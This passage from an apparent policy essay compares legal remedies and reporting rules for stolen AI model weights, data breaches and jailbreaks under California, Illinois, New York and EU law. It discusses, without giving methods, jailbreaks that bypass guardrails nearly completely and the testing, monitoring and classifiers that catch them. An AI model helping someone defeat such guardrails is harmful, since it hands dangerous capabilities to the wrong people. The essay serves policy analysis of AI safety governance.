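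The state laws protect some insiders. In California, a developer may not punish an employee for reporting a serious danger to the authorities if the employee's job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, and it never covered outside researchers. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but most jailbreaks aren't critical safety incidents, so this option rarely helps someone who has found one.

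### Matching the remedy to the failure

Nobody can recall stolen weights, so most of the useful work has to happen before a theft. A law can require encryption, background checks and limits on who may copy the weights, and inspectors can check these measures beforehand. Reporting a theft promptly still helps, because a government can look for the thief and warn likely targets.

Notice is much more useful after a data breach, because victims can still protect themselves if they know what the thief took. That is why the GDPR provides for notifying them as well as a regulator. Better security beforehand matters here too, but it can't replace notice once the data have been stolen.

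A jailbreak usually has no known victims to notify, and the developer can still change the guardrails. Testing finds some jailbreaks before the model is released, and monitoring finds others while people are using them. A minor jailbreak may need only a better classifier, while one that gives real help with a biological weapon may justify suspending the feature and alerting the government.

European law follows this pattern fairly closely. The American states require large developers to describe how they protect weights they haven't released, but set no minimum. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 does not prescribe "any particular standards" for these disclosures. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow their frameworks, but this will help only if the frameworks commit developers to enough protection. A law could instead set one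 of RAND's security levels as the minimum for each class of model, but none of the three does.

No law yet uses a severity scale for jailbreaks. When the US government wanted Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it used export controls, which contain no rules about guardrails. Legislators could require a report for any jailbreak that reaches one of the top levels of a shared scale. Developers would then have a reason to score jailbreaks just below the threshold, so someone independent would need to check the scores.

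### The case for a single set of rules

The argument for treating all three failures alike is that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in the wrong hands however it gets there. Some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's capabilities, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a criminal who used one to bypass every guardrail could do nearly as much as someone who stole the weights. One attack on an agent can be both a jailbreak and an intrusion, which makes separate rules look even more artificial. A company may not know for days which kind of failure it faces, and it shouldn't have to choose among several laws before it contacts anyone.

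The state laws already put weight theft, loss of control and catastrophic harm into one definition. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compares the RAISE Act's original 72-hour deadline and procedure to cybersecurity breach reporting.

A single reporting trigger is hard to apply to both jailbreaks and stolen weights. Most of the state definition requires actual harm, which works tolerably for some jailbreaks but doesn't cover stolen weights until it is too late to do much. Requiring a report whenever a protective measure fails would cover stolen weights at once, but it would also cover every minor jailbreak, and the office receiving the reports would struggle to notice the important ones.

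Using a single remedy for both kinds of failure works even less well. Notifying every customer about a jailbreak that touched nobody's data would worry them without giving them anything to do. Retraining a classifier or shutting down the service can stop a jailbreak, but neither prevents a thief who has the weights from using them.

The argument works much better as a case for a single reporting office. A developer could send that office a short first report saying which protection had failed and what the attacker might have reached. As the facts became clearer, officials could apply the rules for weights, personal data or jailbreaks, using more than one set if needed. This would also suit attacks by agents, where the first explanation is often wrong.

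Such an office would still need a trigger that requires early reports of theft without requiring a report of every minor jailbreak. New York's June 2025 text came close by requiring evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that text, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft of its weights that clearly raised the risk, even if no one had been hurt yet.
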